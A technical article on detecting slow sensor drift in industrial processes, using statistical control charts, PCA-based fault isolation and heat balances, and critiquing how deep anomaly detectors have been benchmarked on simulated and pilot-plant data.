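Zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)Zₙ₋₁

T² = Zₙᵀ [λΣ / (2 − λ)]⁻¹ Zₙ

This T² responds strongly to a small difference between A and B because Σ reflects that they normally agree. It needs a slightly higher limit than a chart on A − B because it also detects changes in the tank's temperature. Engineers can calculate the run lengths with CRAN's free package *Statistical Process Control* (2025).

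Moving-average T² gives the last W readings equal weight instead. Zhao and colleagues compare the average of those readings with the average of N reference readings. If δ² is the limit for a single reading, the limit for the moving average is

δ_W² = δ² × (N + W) / (W(N + 1))

When W is much smaller than N, the limit on T² shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/W. A constant fault of size f in direction ξ is certain to trigger an alarm if

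f‖S^(−1/2)ξ‖ > 2δ_W

where S is the covariance matrix of the reference data. "Certain" has the same restricted sense here as for SPE.

A drift isn't constant, so its average over the window replaces f. The table applies the condition to A and B, with 400 reference days and a 1% false-positive rate.

| Window | Average error needed | Detection certain from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.73 °C | day 87 |
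| 7 days | 0.66 °C | day 36 |
| 20 days | 0.40 °C | day 30 |
| 60 days | 0.24 °C | day 38 |

Longer windows detect smaller average errors, but they also include older readings with less drift. For this drift the best window is about 20 days, and a moderately wrong choice delays detection by only about a week. The first alarm will usually come earlier than the days given here.

With 400 reference days, the reference average is uncertain enough that no window, however long, can guarantee detection of an average error below about 0.09 °C in A. Only collecting more healthy data can lower that limit.

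Engineers also add memory to PCA monitoring. *Incipient fault detection with smoothing techniques in statistical process monitoring* (Ji, He and colleagues, 2017) applies two kinds of smoothing to PCA-style alarm statistics and shows better detection of small faults in a simulation and two industrial processes. KAUST's *Getting the jump on industrial failures* describes a combination of PCA and memory charts that detected weak anomalies conventional methods missed in an air-heating system.

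Charts that accumulate past data can still be slow to detect difficult faults. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Agarwal, Mireles Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) notes that PCA combined with CUSUM can detect three notoriously difficult faults in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, but only a relatively long time after they begin. Two of these faults are disturbances in a feed temperature and the third is a sticking valve, so this result is only indirect evidence about drifting sensors.

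### Correlated readings

The run lengths so far assume independent readings. If consecutive readings are positively correlated, false alarms become much more frequent. In an example from Bourazas, a one-sided CUSUM is designed for 200 readings between false alarms, but that number falls to 38 when the correlation between consecutive readings is 0.5.

This mainly affects the chart on A alone, because subtracting B removes the tank's temperature and most of the correlation with it. Unstable prediction errors from a learned model can also cause many false alarms in a CUSUM, as they did in Hong's robot experiments.

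The usual remedy is to fit a time-series model to healthy data and apply the chart to its residuals. With a correlation of 0.5, the model predicts that half of yesterday's deviation will remain today. Its residuals are independent, so the standard limits apply again.

But the model also predicts part of the drift. About half of A's error disappears from the residuals, while their standard deviation falls by only 13%. This reduces the drift to about 0.58 times its former size relative to the noise, and the EWMA on A alone alarms on about day 75 instead of day 54. Stronger correlation reduces the drift further, to a third of its former relative size at a correlation of 0.8.

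Engineers can instead keep the original readings and widen the limits. For the EWMA with λ = 0.133, a correlation of 0.5 makes the smoothed reading vary about 1.6 times as much. The matching limit for A alone rises from 1.5 to 2.4 °C, so A has to drift further before its average reaches the limit.

*Detection of Intermittent Faults* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2020) shows that equal and exponential weights are no longer the best choice when readings are correlated. The paper's chart uses weights calculated from the measured correlations. In simulations it detected short-lived faults better than ordinary moving averages, but it needs enough healthy data to estimate those correlations well.

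### Seasons and wrong baselines

The difference between two healthy sensors' readings can change with the season. Suppose A sits near an outside wall and reads 0.2 °C lower than B in winter, but the engineers set up the chart in summer. In winter, the difference is then 0.7 standard deviations from its baseline, more than the allowance of 0.5. The CUSUM would raise a false alarm after about 19 days on average, almost as quickly as it detects the drift.

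The engineers could include the outdoor temperature in the model of normal behaviour or use a separate baseline for each season. Either method needs data from a full year in which both sensors were healthy. A larger allowance would also prevent these alarms, but it would delay detection of a real drift by about the time the drift takes to grow by the extra allowance.

A short reference period causes a similar problem all year round. An average over 20 days has a standard error of 0.22 standard deviations. If the baseline for A − B is off by that amount, the time between false alarms falls from 465 days to about 165. With 400 reference days, a baseline that is off by one standard error reduces it only to about 430. A baseline that is too high also delays the alarm for an upward drift, but only by about three days if the error is 0.22 standard deviations.

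### Resets after alarms and recalibrations

After a technician recalibrates A, the old total no longer applies, so the chart has to restart. If the engineers also spend the next 30 days measuring a new baseline, the chart isn't running during that time, and drift makes the new baseline 0.31 °C too high. In a noise-free calculation, the CUSUM then alarms 37 days after the recalibration instead of 19. Keeping the old baseline avoids this delay, as long as the recalibration restored A to its earlier accuracy.

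Lucas and Saccucci suggest giving a restarted chart a head start by setting its initial value halfway to the limit. For a lasting shift of half a standard deviation and λ = 0.1, this cuts the average delay from 31 readings to 24. When there is no fault, it reduces the average number of readings before a false alarm only from 500 to 468. A head start helps most when a repair has failed to remove the error. It does little for a new drift that starts from zero, because the head start fades before the error becomes large.

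Resetting the total after an alarm, without changing the baseline, does less harm. If an operator dismisses the first alarm on A − B and resets the CUSUM to zero, the error keeps growing. Without noise, the alarms come on days 19, 24, 28 and 32. False alarms would rarely come so close together or so consistently in the same direction.

Resetting the baseline after every alarm removes this pattern. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) describes a system that deliberately adjusts to lasting changes in its residuals. For each possible starting date, the system multiplies the average residual since that date by the square root of the number of readings since then, and it looks for the largest result. After detecting a change, it waits for more data and takes the recent average residual as the new normal level.

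That adjustment is useful if the prediction model has become outdated and the sensors are accurate. Applied to A − B, it would absorb the drift in small steps, as regular retraining does. A record of the adjustments would still reveal the drift, because they would all go in the same direction and their sum would follow A's error.

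## How can a drifting sensor be told from a process that is really changing?

A sensor's own readings cannot show whether the sensor is drifting or the process is changing, because either can produce the same numbers. A second sensor reveals that something is wrong, and a third sensor or a physical model of the process can often show what is wrong. Engineers call this second step fault isolation, and they usually assume that only one thing has gone wrong.

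### One reading, two unknowns

Thermometer A's readings determine only the sum of the true temperature and the sensor's error. Adding any slow curve to one and subtracting it from the other would not change the readings.

The earlier calculations for A alone assumed that the tank's average temperature stayed at 70 °C, so any lasting rise in A's reading had to come from the sensor. In a real plant, the average may move too. If the true temperature and the sensor's error both follow random walks, taking small independent steps every day, their sum is also a random walk. Only the combined size of the steps could then be estimated from the readings, even with years of data.

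Software can still produce separate estimates. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that tracks hidden quantities from noisy readings, splits each lasting change between the tank's temperature and the sensor's error according to the step sizes the engineer assumed for each. If the assumed steps in the tank's temperature are twice as large as those in the sensor's error, the filter attributes about four fifths of the change to the tank. If A rises by 1 °C and stays there, the filter would report a tank temperature of 70.8 °C and a sensor error of 0.2 °C, whatever the real cause.

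Comparing A with B can reveal drift without identifying which sensor has drifted. A gap of 1 °C could mean that A reads 1 °C high, that B reads 1 °C low, or that each is off by half a degree in opposite directions.

### Using a heat balance in a closed loop

If a controller with integral action holds sensor A's reading at 70 °C as A drifts upward, the tank will have cooled to 69 °C by day 50. Sensor B correctly reads 69 °C, but an operator could conclude that B is faulty, or that the tank is badly mixed and colder near B.

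The cooling system provides independent evidence. Suppose water enters the tank at 90 °C and a coil cools it. If little heat escapes through the walls, the coil must remove

Q = F × c × (T_in − T)

where F is the flow, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, T_in is the temperature of the incoming water and T is the tank's temperature. At 2 kg per second, F × c is 8.4 kW per degree. The coil therefore removes 168 kW from a tank at 70 °C and 176 kW from a tank at 69 °C. Engineers can measure Q from the coolant's flow and its rise in temperature, without using A or B.

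| What has happened | A | B | Cooling valve | Heat removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads 1 °C high | 70 °C | 69 °C | further open | 176 kW |
| B reads 1 °C low | 70 °C | 69 °C | unchanged | 168 kW |
| Deposits foul the coil | 70 °C | 70 °C | further open | 168 kW |
| The incoming water is 1 °C warmer | 70 °C | 70 °C | further open | 176 kW |
| The water is 1 °C warmer and B reads 1 °C low | 70 °C | 69 °C | further open | 176 kW |

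The engineers can't tell drift from fouling by the valve position alone, because a fouled coil needs more coolant to remove the same heat. They can use the heat balance to tell the two apart, but because the first and last rows are identical, they must also measure the temperature of the incoming water.

The balance also needs accurate instruments. A 1% error in the measured heat or water flow changes the estimate of T by 0.2 °C, so a 5% error could be mistaken for the whole 1 °C drift.

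### Contribution plots

In PCA monitoring, an SPE alarm shows that the sensors no longer agree in the usual way. A contribution plot divides the SPE among the sensors by squaring each one's residual, and the operator checks the sensor with the largest share. With only A and B, each sensor always contributes half, so the plot can't show which one is drifting.

Suppose the engineers add a third thermometer, C, with the same noise as the others. If A reads 1 °C high, the model's estimate of the tank's temperature rises by a third of a degree, which leaves residuals of +0.67 °C for A and −0.33 °C each for B and C. A contributes 67% of the SPE, and B and C contribute 17% each although both are healthy. This spreading of one sensor's error over others is called smearing.

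Smearing can make a healthy sensor look the most faulty. Alcala and Qin prove this in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* with three sensors that obey a single relation. If the sensors have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33 in that relation, their shares of the SPE are 64%, 25% and 11%, whichever one is faulty. The first sensor therefore has the largest share even when the third is faulty, however large the fault is.

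Bai (2005) notes in *Statistical Modeling and Sensor Fault Diagnosis Using PCA* that contribution plots also depend on how engineers scale the data. In Bai's simulations, likelihood-ratio tests that use an estimate of each sensor's noise identified faulty sensors much better.

### Reconstructing each sensor from the others

Reconstruction replaces one sensor's reading with the value that the other sensors imply, then recalculates the SPE. If the SPE drops to a normal level, the replaced sensor was probably at fault. Lieftucht, Kruger and Irwin, in *Improved Diagnosis of Sensor Faults Using Multivariate Statistics*, give the replacement for sensor i as

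zᵢ = Σ cᵢⱼzⱼ / (1 − cᵢᵢ), summed over the other sensors j

where cᵢⱼ is the weight that the PCA model gives sensor j when estimating sensor i. With three equal thermometers, every weight is one third, so the replacement for A is simply the average of B and C. With two thermometers, the replacement for A is B and the replacement for B is A.

| Situation, ignoring noise | SPE | After replacing A | After replacing B | After replacing C |
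|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only, A reads 1 °C high | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Three thermometers, A reads 1 °C high | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three thermometers, A and C read 1 °C high | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Dunia and colleagues turned this comparison into a sensor validity index. A common form divides the SPE after replacement by the SPE before it, so a value near 0 indicates a faulty sensor and a value near 1 a healthy one. When only A is wrong, the index is 0 for A and 0.75 for both B and C. Noise makes the index fluctuate, and Dunia and colleagues describe its smoothing as an important setting.

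Alcala and Qin use the drop in SPE as a new kind of contribution:

reconstruction-based contribution = x̃ᵢ² / c̃ᵢᵢ

Here x̃ᵢ is the sensor's residual, and c̃ᵢᵢ is the share of a fault in that sensor that appears in its own residual. They prove that if only one sensor is faulty, and the fault is so large that normal variation hardly matters, no other sensor has a larger contribution. Other sensors can still tie with it. When the model has only one residual direction, as with A and B, all sensors that affect that direction tie.

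They also tested smaller faults, in 2,000 simulated cases with six sensors. Among the faults that SPE detected, ordinary contributions identified the right sensor 78% of the time and reconstruction-based contributions 91%. With contributions to an index that combines SPE and T², the rates were 95% and 98%, respectively.

Early drift is harder to trace than these averages suggest. With three thermometers and one day's readings, reconstruction identifies A as the drifting sensor 42% of the time on day 10, 60% on day 20 and 96% on day 50. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Averaging the residuals over several days would identify A sooner.

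Reconstruction also changes the alarm limits. Lieftucht and colleagues show that replacing a reading removes one direction from the residuals, which makes the old SPE limit too loose. They also show that T² can raise alarms even after software has replaced the faulty sensor's reading. With three thermometers, the 99% SPE limit should drop from 0.37 to 0.27 after software replaces A's reading. Keeping the old limit would cut the false-positive rate to about 0.2% and make a second drifting sensor harder to notice.

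### Structured residuals

Engineers can also design a set of residuals so that each one is unaffected by a particular sensor. With three thermometers, A, B and C, the residuals are A − B, A − C and B − C, each of which leaves out one thermometer. If A drifts, A − B and A − C grow while B − C stays small, which identifies A as the drifting sensor. Two thermometers provide only one residual, which depends on both, so it can't show which one drifted.

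Qin and Guiver's patent, *Sensor validation apparatus and method*, extends the idea to larger plants. The software constructs each residual to be unaffected by one sensor and as sensitive as possible to faults in the others. After finding the faulty sensor, it fits a line to the estimated error over time. A clear slope indicates drift, and a flat line away from zero indicates bias.

The patent also describes when a process change looks different from a sensor fault. Each sensor fault shifts the readings in a particular direction; a fault in A, for example, changes only A's reading. If a process change shifts the readings in a direction that matches no single sensor's fault, all the structured residuals respond. Suppose poor mixing makes the water near A 1 °C warmer and the water near C 0.5 °C warmer. None of the three differences stays at zero, so a fault in one thermometer can't explain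 the readings. But if only the water near A warms, the readings match a fault in A exactly.

Qin and Guiver added artificial sensor faults to data from a simulated process and an industrial reactor, then tested the method on the result. These tests show that the method can find a faulty sensor, but they provide little evidence about how it handles real process changes that resemble a sensor fault.

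### When the answer is unique

A model of how the process changes over time can take the place of a third sensor. *Data-Driven Fault Isolation in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Sheikhi, de Albuquerque Gleizer and colleagues, 2025) proves when this works for linear systems with known inputs and no noise, assuming that any subset of the sensors is enough to work out the system's internal state.

With more than two sensors, a fault in one can't produce the same evidence as a fault in another. With exactly two, a fault is ambiguous if it follows a pattern the system could produce by itself from a different starting state. Suppose a tank loses half of any extra warmth each day. If thermometer A reads too high by an amount that halves each day, the readings are the same as if the tank had started warmer and thermometer B read too low by that amount. A steadily growing error doesn't fit that pattern,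 so in theory the model and two thermometers are enough to identify A as the one drifting.

In practice, this requires knowing everything that heats or cools the tank. If the incoming water gradually warmed and nobody measured it, a steady rise would be possible even if A had no fault. Sheikhi and colleagues also show that a fault in an actuator, such as a valve, can look like a sensor fault if its effects on all the other sensors cancel out.

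The proofs for reconstruction and structured residuals mostly concern one faulty sensor. If the tank is at 70 °C and A and C both read 1 °C high, all the calculations identify B as the faulty sensor, because the readings are the same as those from a tank at 71 °C with B reading 1 °C low. *Subspace Approach to Multidimensional Fault Identification and Reconstruction* (Dunia and Qin, 1998) gives conditions for isolating faults that affect several sensors, but three thermometers cannot settle this case, because both explanations fit the readings equally well once faults in pairs of sensors are considered.

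In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues simulated pairs of equal faults in a six-sensor process. Ordinary contributions to SPE identified the faults correctly at most 7% of the time. Reconstruction-based contributions, the best method for single faults, did worse on pairs than choosing the readings furthest from their averages. That check suits large faults, and the largest simulated errors were roughly ten times a sensor's normal standard deviation. The check would not help much with a 1 °C drift in a tank that normally varies by 2 °C.

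### Sensors that drift together

Sensors of the same type often drift together because they age under the same conditions. In *Characterizing Long-term Wear and Tear of Ion-Selective pH Sensors*, Ohmura, Thürlimann and colleagues (2018) exposed 12 pH sensors of five types to treated urine in a two-year experiment. They removed the sensors 47 times and measured each one's error in solutions of known pH.

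All the commercial sensors drifted in the same direction, starting as soon as they were installed. After a year without recalibration, two types would have read about 8.3 in a liquid with a pH of 7. A monitoring system trained on data from these sensors would have had no fault-free reference period.

Comparing two sensors of the same type gave late warnings. Ohmura and colleagues considered an alarm that would trigger when a pair differed by the equivalent of 0.1 pH units. For the three commercial types with a full year of data, the pairs first differed by that much on days 79, 127 and 309. By then, the error in each sensor already exceeded 0.1.

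Comparing sensors of different types worked better. One type drifted about three times as far as another in the first year, so the difference between their readings was about two thirds of the faster sensor's error. In the plotted pair, this difference was nearly proportional to each sensor's error. The difference could therefore show how far both sensors had drifted, but only if the ratio between their drifts stayed the same. In the second year, one type's drift reversed direction, at different times in its two sensors.

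### Ageing equipment and models that adapt

Catalyst ageing can look like sensor drift in a chemical reactor. A catalyst speeds up a reaction but gradually loses activity, so the reactor makes less product at the same temperature. Output also falls when a thermometer drifts upwards, because the controller keeps the reactor too cold. For a reaction near 70 °C with a typical activation energy of 80 kJ per mole, cooling by 1 °C slows the reaction by about 8%. Operators who see only the temperature reading and the output could mistake a 1 °C drift for an 8% loss of catalyst activity.

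According to *Differentiation between Process and Equipment Drifts in Chemical Plants* (Eydam, Furtner and colleagues, 2025), operators who mistake an instrument's error for a process change adjust the operating point when the process has not changed, and product quality falls.

The method represents each known kind of drift as a direction in the data, then expresses a new measurement as a mixture of those directions. The mixture is unique only if the directions are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others, so distinguishing four kinds of drift requires at least four measured quantities. At a control valve in a working plant, the method combined density and temperature with two diagnostic signals, the measurement gain and the signal-to-noise ratio. This distinguished gas bubbles, which disturb the flow measurement, from a real fall in the liquid's density. The diagnoses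 came from matching groups of data to drifts using a model, and the paper reports no independent check of them. The method also assumes a steady process and a complete list of possible drifts.

Many plants deal with ageing by letting the monitoring model adapt. Recursive PCA updates its averages, correlations and alarm limits with each sample, for example by

new average = μ × old average + (1 − μ) × new sample

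With μ = 0.967, the model's memory is about 30 days. When the model is applied to A and B, its estimate of their average difference follows the drift with a lag of at most 0.6 °C. The growing disagreement also increases the estimated normal variation, which widens the limits. The daily chance of an SPE alarm peaks at 3% to 4% around day 25 and drops below 1% after about day 50. A fixed model has an 83% chance of an alarm on day 50. Updating the model only on days without an alarm hardly helps, since most days have none.

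With a memory of 400 days, the average difference reaches the limit on about day 45, not much later than day 36 for a fixed model. The memory therefore has to be much longer than drift takes to become visible, and much shorter than the process takes to change. If the coil fouls about as fast as A drifts, no memory length meets both conditions. *Data-Driven Drift Detection in Real Process Tanks* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Kazemi and colleagues in which incremental PCA, a similar method, distinguished faults from time-varying events in simulated data.

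### Methods for slow trends

Cointegration analysis is used to find a stable relation between quantities that have no stable average. If the tank's temperature follows a random walk, A and B both wander, but A − B stays near zero. Engineers estimate the weights of a combination like A − B from a reference period, then monitor the combination as a residual. A real change in the tank's temperature cancels out of the residual, but a drift in A gives it a trend.

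The method assumes that process changes leave the relation intact and that the sensors were healthy in the reference period. If A drifted by 0.02 °C a day and B by 0.01 °C a day in that period, while the tank's average temperature stayed constant, the combination without a trend would be A − 2B. A model built on it would not flag continued drift in both sensors. Fouling breaks the first assumption because it changes the relation between valve position and temperature without any sensor fault.

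Slow feature analysis searches for the combinations of sensors that change most slowly relative to their overall spread. It measures this by

average of (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² / variance of y

A quantity that varies independently from day to day, such as the tank's temperature in the example, scores 2. If A drifts throughout a 400-day record, A − B scores 0.03, so the method picks out the drift clearly. But a fouling coil or an ageing catalyst also produces a slow feature. The method relies on slow and fast changes having different causes, which doesn't help when the sensor and the process both change slowly.

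Some monitoring systems track the speed of slow features as well as their level, and classify an unusual level with a normal speed as a move to new operating conditions. Drift in A fits that description because it adds only 0.02 °C a day to A − B, whose normal day-to-day changes have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C.

Removing the process trend first can make a small fault easier to detect. *An incipient fault detection approach via detrending and denoising* (2018) reports better detection than a standard T²-type test on two simulated processes, one of them the Tennessee Eastman plant, and on a satellite control system. For sensor drift, the trend has to come from something other than the suspect sensor, because subtracting a smooth curve fitted to that sensor's own readings would remove the drift along with the process trend.

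### Drift in real process tanks

Hansen and colleagues tested drift detection on ordinary operating data from five process tanks at three wastewater plants. They were mainly concerned with ammonia sensors. When one reads too high, the controller can pump too much air into the tank and waste energy.

They first tried to label the faults by hand in the tank whose data were easiest to interpret, but they could not do so reliably, partly because operators sometimes changed the control settings instead of calibrating a sensor. They also trained a model to predict each measurement without using the previous reading, which would already contain most of the drift. However, changes in control settings made the predictions poor.

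The local outlier factor looked like the most promising method. It scores how isolated a day's values are from those of similar days. Hansen and colleagues applied it to daily averages of flow, ammonia, nitrate and dissolved oxygen, comparing each day with the previous 99. They then inspected plots of the data to decide what had caused each alarm.

| Tank | Alarms | Mainly caused by sensor drift |
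|---|---|---|
| Plant 2, tank 1 (air pumps switch on and off) | 28 | 6 |
| Plant 2, tank 2 | 24 | 1 |
| Other three tanks combined | 25 | 0 |

Higher flow or higher concentrations caused most of the alarms. In plant 2, the team also removed alarms that occurred in both tanks at once, since heavy rain affects both but a faulty sensor usually affects only one. In tank 1, this raised the share of alarms due to drift from 21% to 56%. Comparing tanks has limits because operators often give them different control settings.

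These figures do not give a detection rate. Plant 2 had no calibration log, so nobody could check the seven drift diagnoses against a reference measurement or count the drifts the method missed. The logs at the other two plants had only three or four laboratory measurements per tank and ended months before the sensor data did.

The difference between the tanks is also hard to interpret. Every tank except tank 1 at plant 2 used a controller that continuously adjusts the air supply to hold ammonia at a setpoint. This control may have hidden the drift, as in the thermometer example, but it also made drift harder to recognise in the plots. Hansen and colleagues could identify only extreme drift or drift that caused excess aeration, and only in tanks that switch the air on and off.

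In several cases the 99-day reference window already included drifted readings, which made later ones look less unusual. Operators sometimes compensated for a drifting ammonia sensor by raising its setpoint. This corrected the air supply but made the wrong readings part of normal operation, and these setpoint changes never appeared in the logs.

The method generally missed sensors that drifted downwards. A well-run plant also produces low ammonia and nitrate readings, so a sensor that reads too low can make the treatment look better than it is.

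## How have deep anomaly detectors done on industrial data and small faults?

Deep anomaly detectors, which use neural networks with several layers, can detect most faults in the standard simulated chemical plant, including some that PCA misses. They score much lower on data from real plants. Neither finding is strong evidence about slow sensor drift, because very few of the tests include it.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

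Few researchers have plant data with reliable fault labels, so most test their detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that J. J. Downs and E. F. Vogel published in 1993. *Three-layer Approach to Detect Anomalies in Industrial Environments based on Machine Learning* (2020) lists the simulated plant's five main units as a reactor, a condenser, a vapour–liquid separator, a recycle compressor and a product stripper. Four chemical reactions turn the raw materials into two products. A detector receives 52 variables, including 41 measurements and 11 control actions such as valve positions.

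Researchers can choose when a fault starts, so they know exactly which samples are faulty. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (Li and Shao, 2021) lists 20 faults: seven sudden steps, five random variations, two sticking valves, one slow drift in the chemical reactions (fault 13) and five with no stated cause. None of the 15 faults with a stated cause is a sensor error.

### Faults 3, 9 and 15

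Three of the faults have become the usual test for incipient faults, which are small compared with normal variation. Li and Shao cite earlier researchers who found no observable change in the average or spread of the data during these faults and concluded that the data contain too little information to detect them. Many studies therefore leave out the three faults, which also raises the studies' average scores.

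In *Autoencoder-assisted Feature Ensemble Net for Incipient Faults*, Gao, Wang and Chen (2024) tested several detectors on these faults. The table shows the share of samples that triggered an alarm.

| Condition | What happens | PCA | Gao and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 3 | the temperature of one feed jumps to a new level | 6% | 98% |
| Fault 9 | the temperature of the same feed varies at random | 8% | 98% |
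| Fault 15 | the condenser's cooling-water valve sticks | 3% | 96% |
| Normal operation | no fault | 2% | 1% |

These faults are small but not slow. The feed temperature in fault 3 reaches its new level at once, while the error in a drifting thermometer takes weeks or months to grow. PCA flagged 97.5% of the samples in fault 13, the one slow drift on the list, presumably because that drift soon becomes large.

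The network starts from seven scores for each sample, based on PCA and Mahalanobis distances. It then measures how those scores vary together over a window of 150 consecutive samples, or 7.5 hours. Autoencoders compress the result, and the detector raises an alarm when the compressed values are far from their normal averages. It applies the window twice, so each decision depends on about 15 hours of data.

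Most of the improvement over PCA seems to come from the windows. Without the window steps, the network detected only 5%, 8% and 2% of the samples from the three faults. An earlier version that used windows, but PCA instead of autoencoders, detected 92%, 94% and 81%. The autoencoders helped most with the sticking valve. CUSUM and EWMA charts, which need no neural network, also gain their sensitivity from past readings.

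The percentages are less certain than they look because neighbouring decisions share nearly all their data. The 2,000 faulty samples in each test make only about 13 separate windows of 150 samples. Faults other than the three famous ones can also be hard to detect. In the same test, PCA missed at least 96% of the samples from faults 5, 16 and 21.

A 15-hour window would do little to reveal drift in thermometer A on its own. It would average out the sensor's noise but not the tank's day-to-day temperature variation of 2 °C, which hides the drift.

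### Detectors that train on labelled faults

Gao and colleagues' network is unsupervised, so it trains only on normal data. A supervised detector has an easier task, because it also trains on labelled examples of the same simulated faults it has to find. Gao and colleagues report that the best supervised results on faults 3, 9 and 15 were 96%, 92% and 70%.

Plants seldom have labelled examples of slow drift. In the wastewater plants Hansen and colleagues studied, nobody could label the drift reliably even after looking through the data. Engineers could instead add artificial drift to healthy readings. But a network trained on this data would learn the speeds and shapes of drift the engineers had chosen, and the data would not include the controller's response to the wrong reading.

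Accuracy can also overstate how well a supervised detector works. Li and Shao trained 18 networks, one for normal operation and one for each of 17 faults, each with a yes-or-no output for its condition. If the 18 conditions are equally common, a network that always outputs no is right 17 times out of 18, or 94.4% of the time. Li and Shao report an accuracy above 94% after shrinking the networks by 91.5%. But with one of their compression methods, 10 of the 18 networks scored exactly 94.4%, so those networks may never have detected anything.

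### An untrained network that scored 0.93

Hartung, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data*, made the first large comparison of unsupervised deep detectors on the simulator. They tested 27 methods and ranked them partly by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of faulty samples that trigger an alarm).

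F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The 27 methods scored between 0.907 and 0.970. One of them was an untrained autoencoder with random weights, included as a baseline. It scored 0.9333, the same as seven trained methods and better than eight others.

An untrained network can detect these faults partly because they are large and lasting. Its output probably depends very little on its input, so its reconstruction error is roughly the distance of each reading from a fixed value. That distance is enough to detect a fault that pushes many readings far from normal.

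The F1 score itself may explain more. A detector that raises an alarm on every sample has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of samples that are faulty, f. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2f / (1 + f)

If seven eighths of the samples are faulty, a method that raises an alarm on every sample scores exactly 0.9333. Eight different methods tied at exactly this score, which suggests that they all raised an alarm on every sample. This isn't certain, because the eight lowest-ranked methods scored less, though they could presumably have done the same.

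A detector's F1 score also depends on how common faults are in the test data. On day 159 of the drift, an alarm for readings above 72.6 °C catches 62% of thermometer A's drifted readings and flags 10% of healthy ones. If half the test readings are drifted, its F1 score is 0.72. If only 5% are drifted, the score falls to 0.35, even though the alarm limit and the rate of false alarms on healthy days are the same.

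The 2023 benchmark compared the methods by their best F1 scores and used labelled test data to choose each method's settings. Engineers installing a detector have to choose its settings and threshold before the fault occurs, usually without any labelled faults.

### How point adjustment inflates scores

Many studies of anomaly detection in time series use point adjustment, a scoring rule that counts every sample in a fault as detected if the detector raises an alarm on any one of them. The reasoning is that an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating. But a lucky alarm earns so much credit that guessing can score very well.

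Suppose a detector ignores the data and raises an alarm on a random 1% of samples. In a fault that lasts n samples, the probability of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

A detector that flags 1% of samples at random has a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one sample in a 500-sample fault. Point adjustment then counts every sample in that fault as detected. If such faults make up a fifth of the test data, the random detector has an F1 score of about 0.98 with point adjustment and 0.02 without it.

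Point adjustment inflates scores most for long faults, so it is especially misleading for slow drift. If A drifts for a year, a detector that raises an alarm on a random 1% of days has a 97% chance of raising at least one. Point adjustment would then count all 365 days as detected, even if the only alarm came on the last day, when A already read 7.3 °C high.

Point adjustment probably does not explain the untrained network's score, because Hartung and colleagues say they counted each moment separately. Other scoring rules give credit in proportion to how much of a fault the alarms cover. This removes most of the reward for a single lucky alarm, but these scores, like AUROC, do not depend on whether the alarms came early or late in the fault.

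### From the simulator to a pilot plant

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked 30 methods, 26 deep and four classical, to test whether success on the simulator carries over to real equipment. It cites a review in which only 12% of methods had been tested at all on real industrial data.

The data came from a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich, which separates liquids by boiling. The plant ran with water, a butanol-water mixture, and a mixture used to make a fuel additive called OME. The average F1 score fell from 0.859 on the simulator to 0.532 on the three plant datasets, and no method scored above 0.718 on any of them.

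Part of this fall probably comes from the mix of samples, since simulator faults last for most of a test run while plant anomalies are intermittent. The table compares the plant results with those of a detector that always raises an alarm.

| Plant data | Anomalous share of test samples | F1 if always in alarm | Average F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 25% | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
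| OME | 36% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The third column comes from the formula above, which counts samples one by one. Hartung and colleagues score the overlap between alarms and anomalies, and their rule penalises one long alarm that covers several anomalies. A constant alarm would do worse under that rule, so the comparison is rough. Still, a constant alarm could score about 0.93 in the earlier simulator test and only about 0.50 on average here, so F1 would probably fall a lot even if the detectors worked equally well on both.

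The benchmark's other measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, averages precision over all thresholds. Under the usual definition, a detector that guesses at random scores about the share of samples that are anomalous, which averages 0.34 across the three datasets. The 30 methods averaged 0.361 on the plant data and 0.906 on the simulator. The best score on the plant data was 0.597, so at least one method did much better than guessing, but the typical method may have done only slightly better.

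The ranking of the methods changed too. LSTM-2S2-P, a network that predicts the next readings, tied for 25th out of 27 in the 2023 comparison, but in 2026 it had the best F1 score on both the water and butanol data. Rank on the simulator was therefore a poor guide to which method would do best on the plant.

### Which difference lowered the scores?

Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the lower scores in 2026: real faults develop gradually, controllers partly hide them, and sensor noise is 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulator. All three are plausible, and the first two also help hide the drift in thermometer A.

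The design cannot separate these reasons, because the simulator and the plant differ in all three respects, as well as in their equipment, their faults and the share of anomalous samples. Adding more noise to the simulator while changing nothing else would test the noise explanation. Similarly, replacing its sudden steps with slow ramps would test the effect of gradual faults.

One comparison in the plant data goes against the first reason, that slower faults lower detection scores. Hartung and colleagues describe the faults in the butanol data as gradual and those in the OME data as very gradual, with the same noise in both. Yet the average F1 score was higher on the OME data (0.63) than on the butanol data (0.54). Other differences between the two datasets could explain this.

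Hartung and colleagues also rule out labelling errors, saying they know when each anomaly began and ended. That is true of the faults that operators caused on purpose, but Muraleedharan, Ferre and colleagues, who describe the plant in *Experimental time series data with and without anomalies*, identified the naturally occurring anomalies by looking at plots of the data. They may have missed small or slow ones, and detecting one of these would then count as a false alarm.

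The two papers also give conflicting accounts of the training data. Muraleedharan and colleagues describe the training runs as free of anomalies, while Hartung and colleagues report that 4% to 24% of the training samples are anomalous. If Hartung and colleagues are right, some detectors may have learned faults as normal behaviour, and a flexible network might be especially good at reproducing them.

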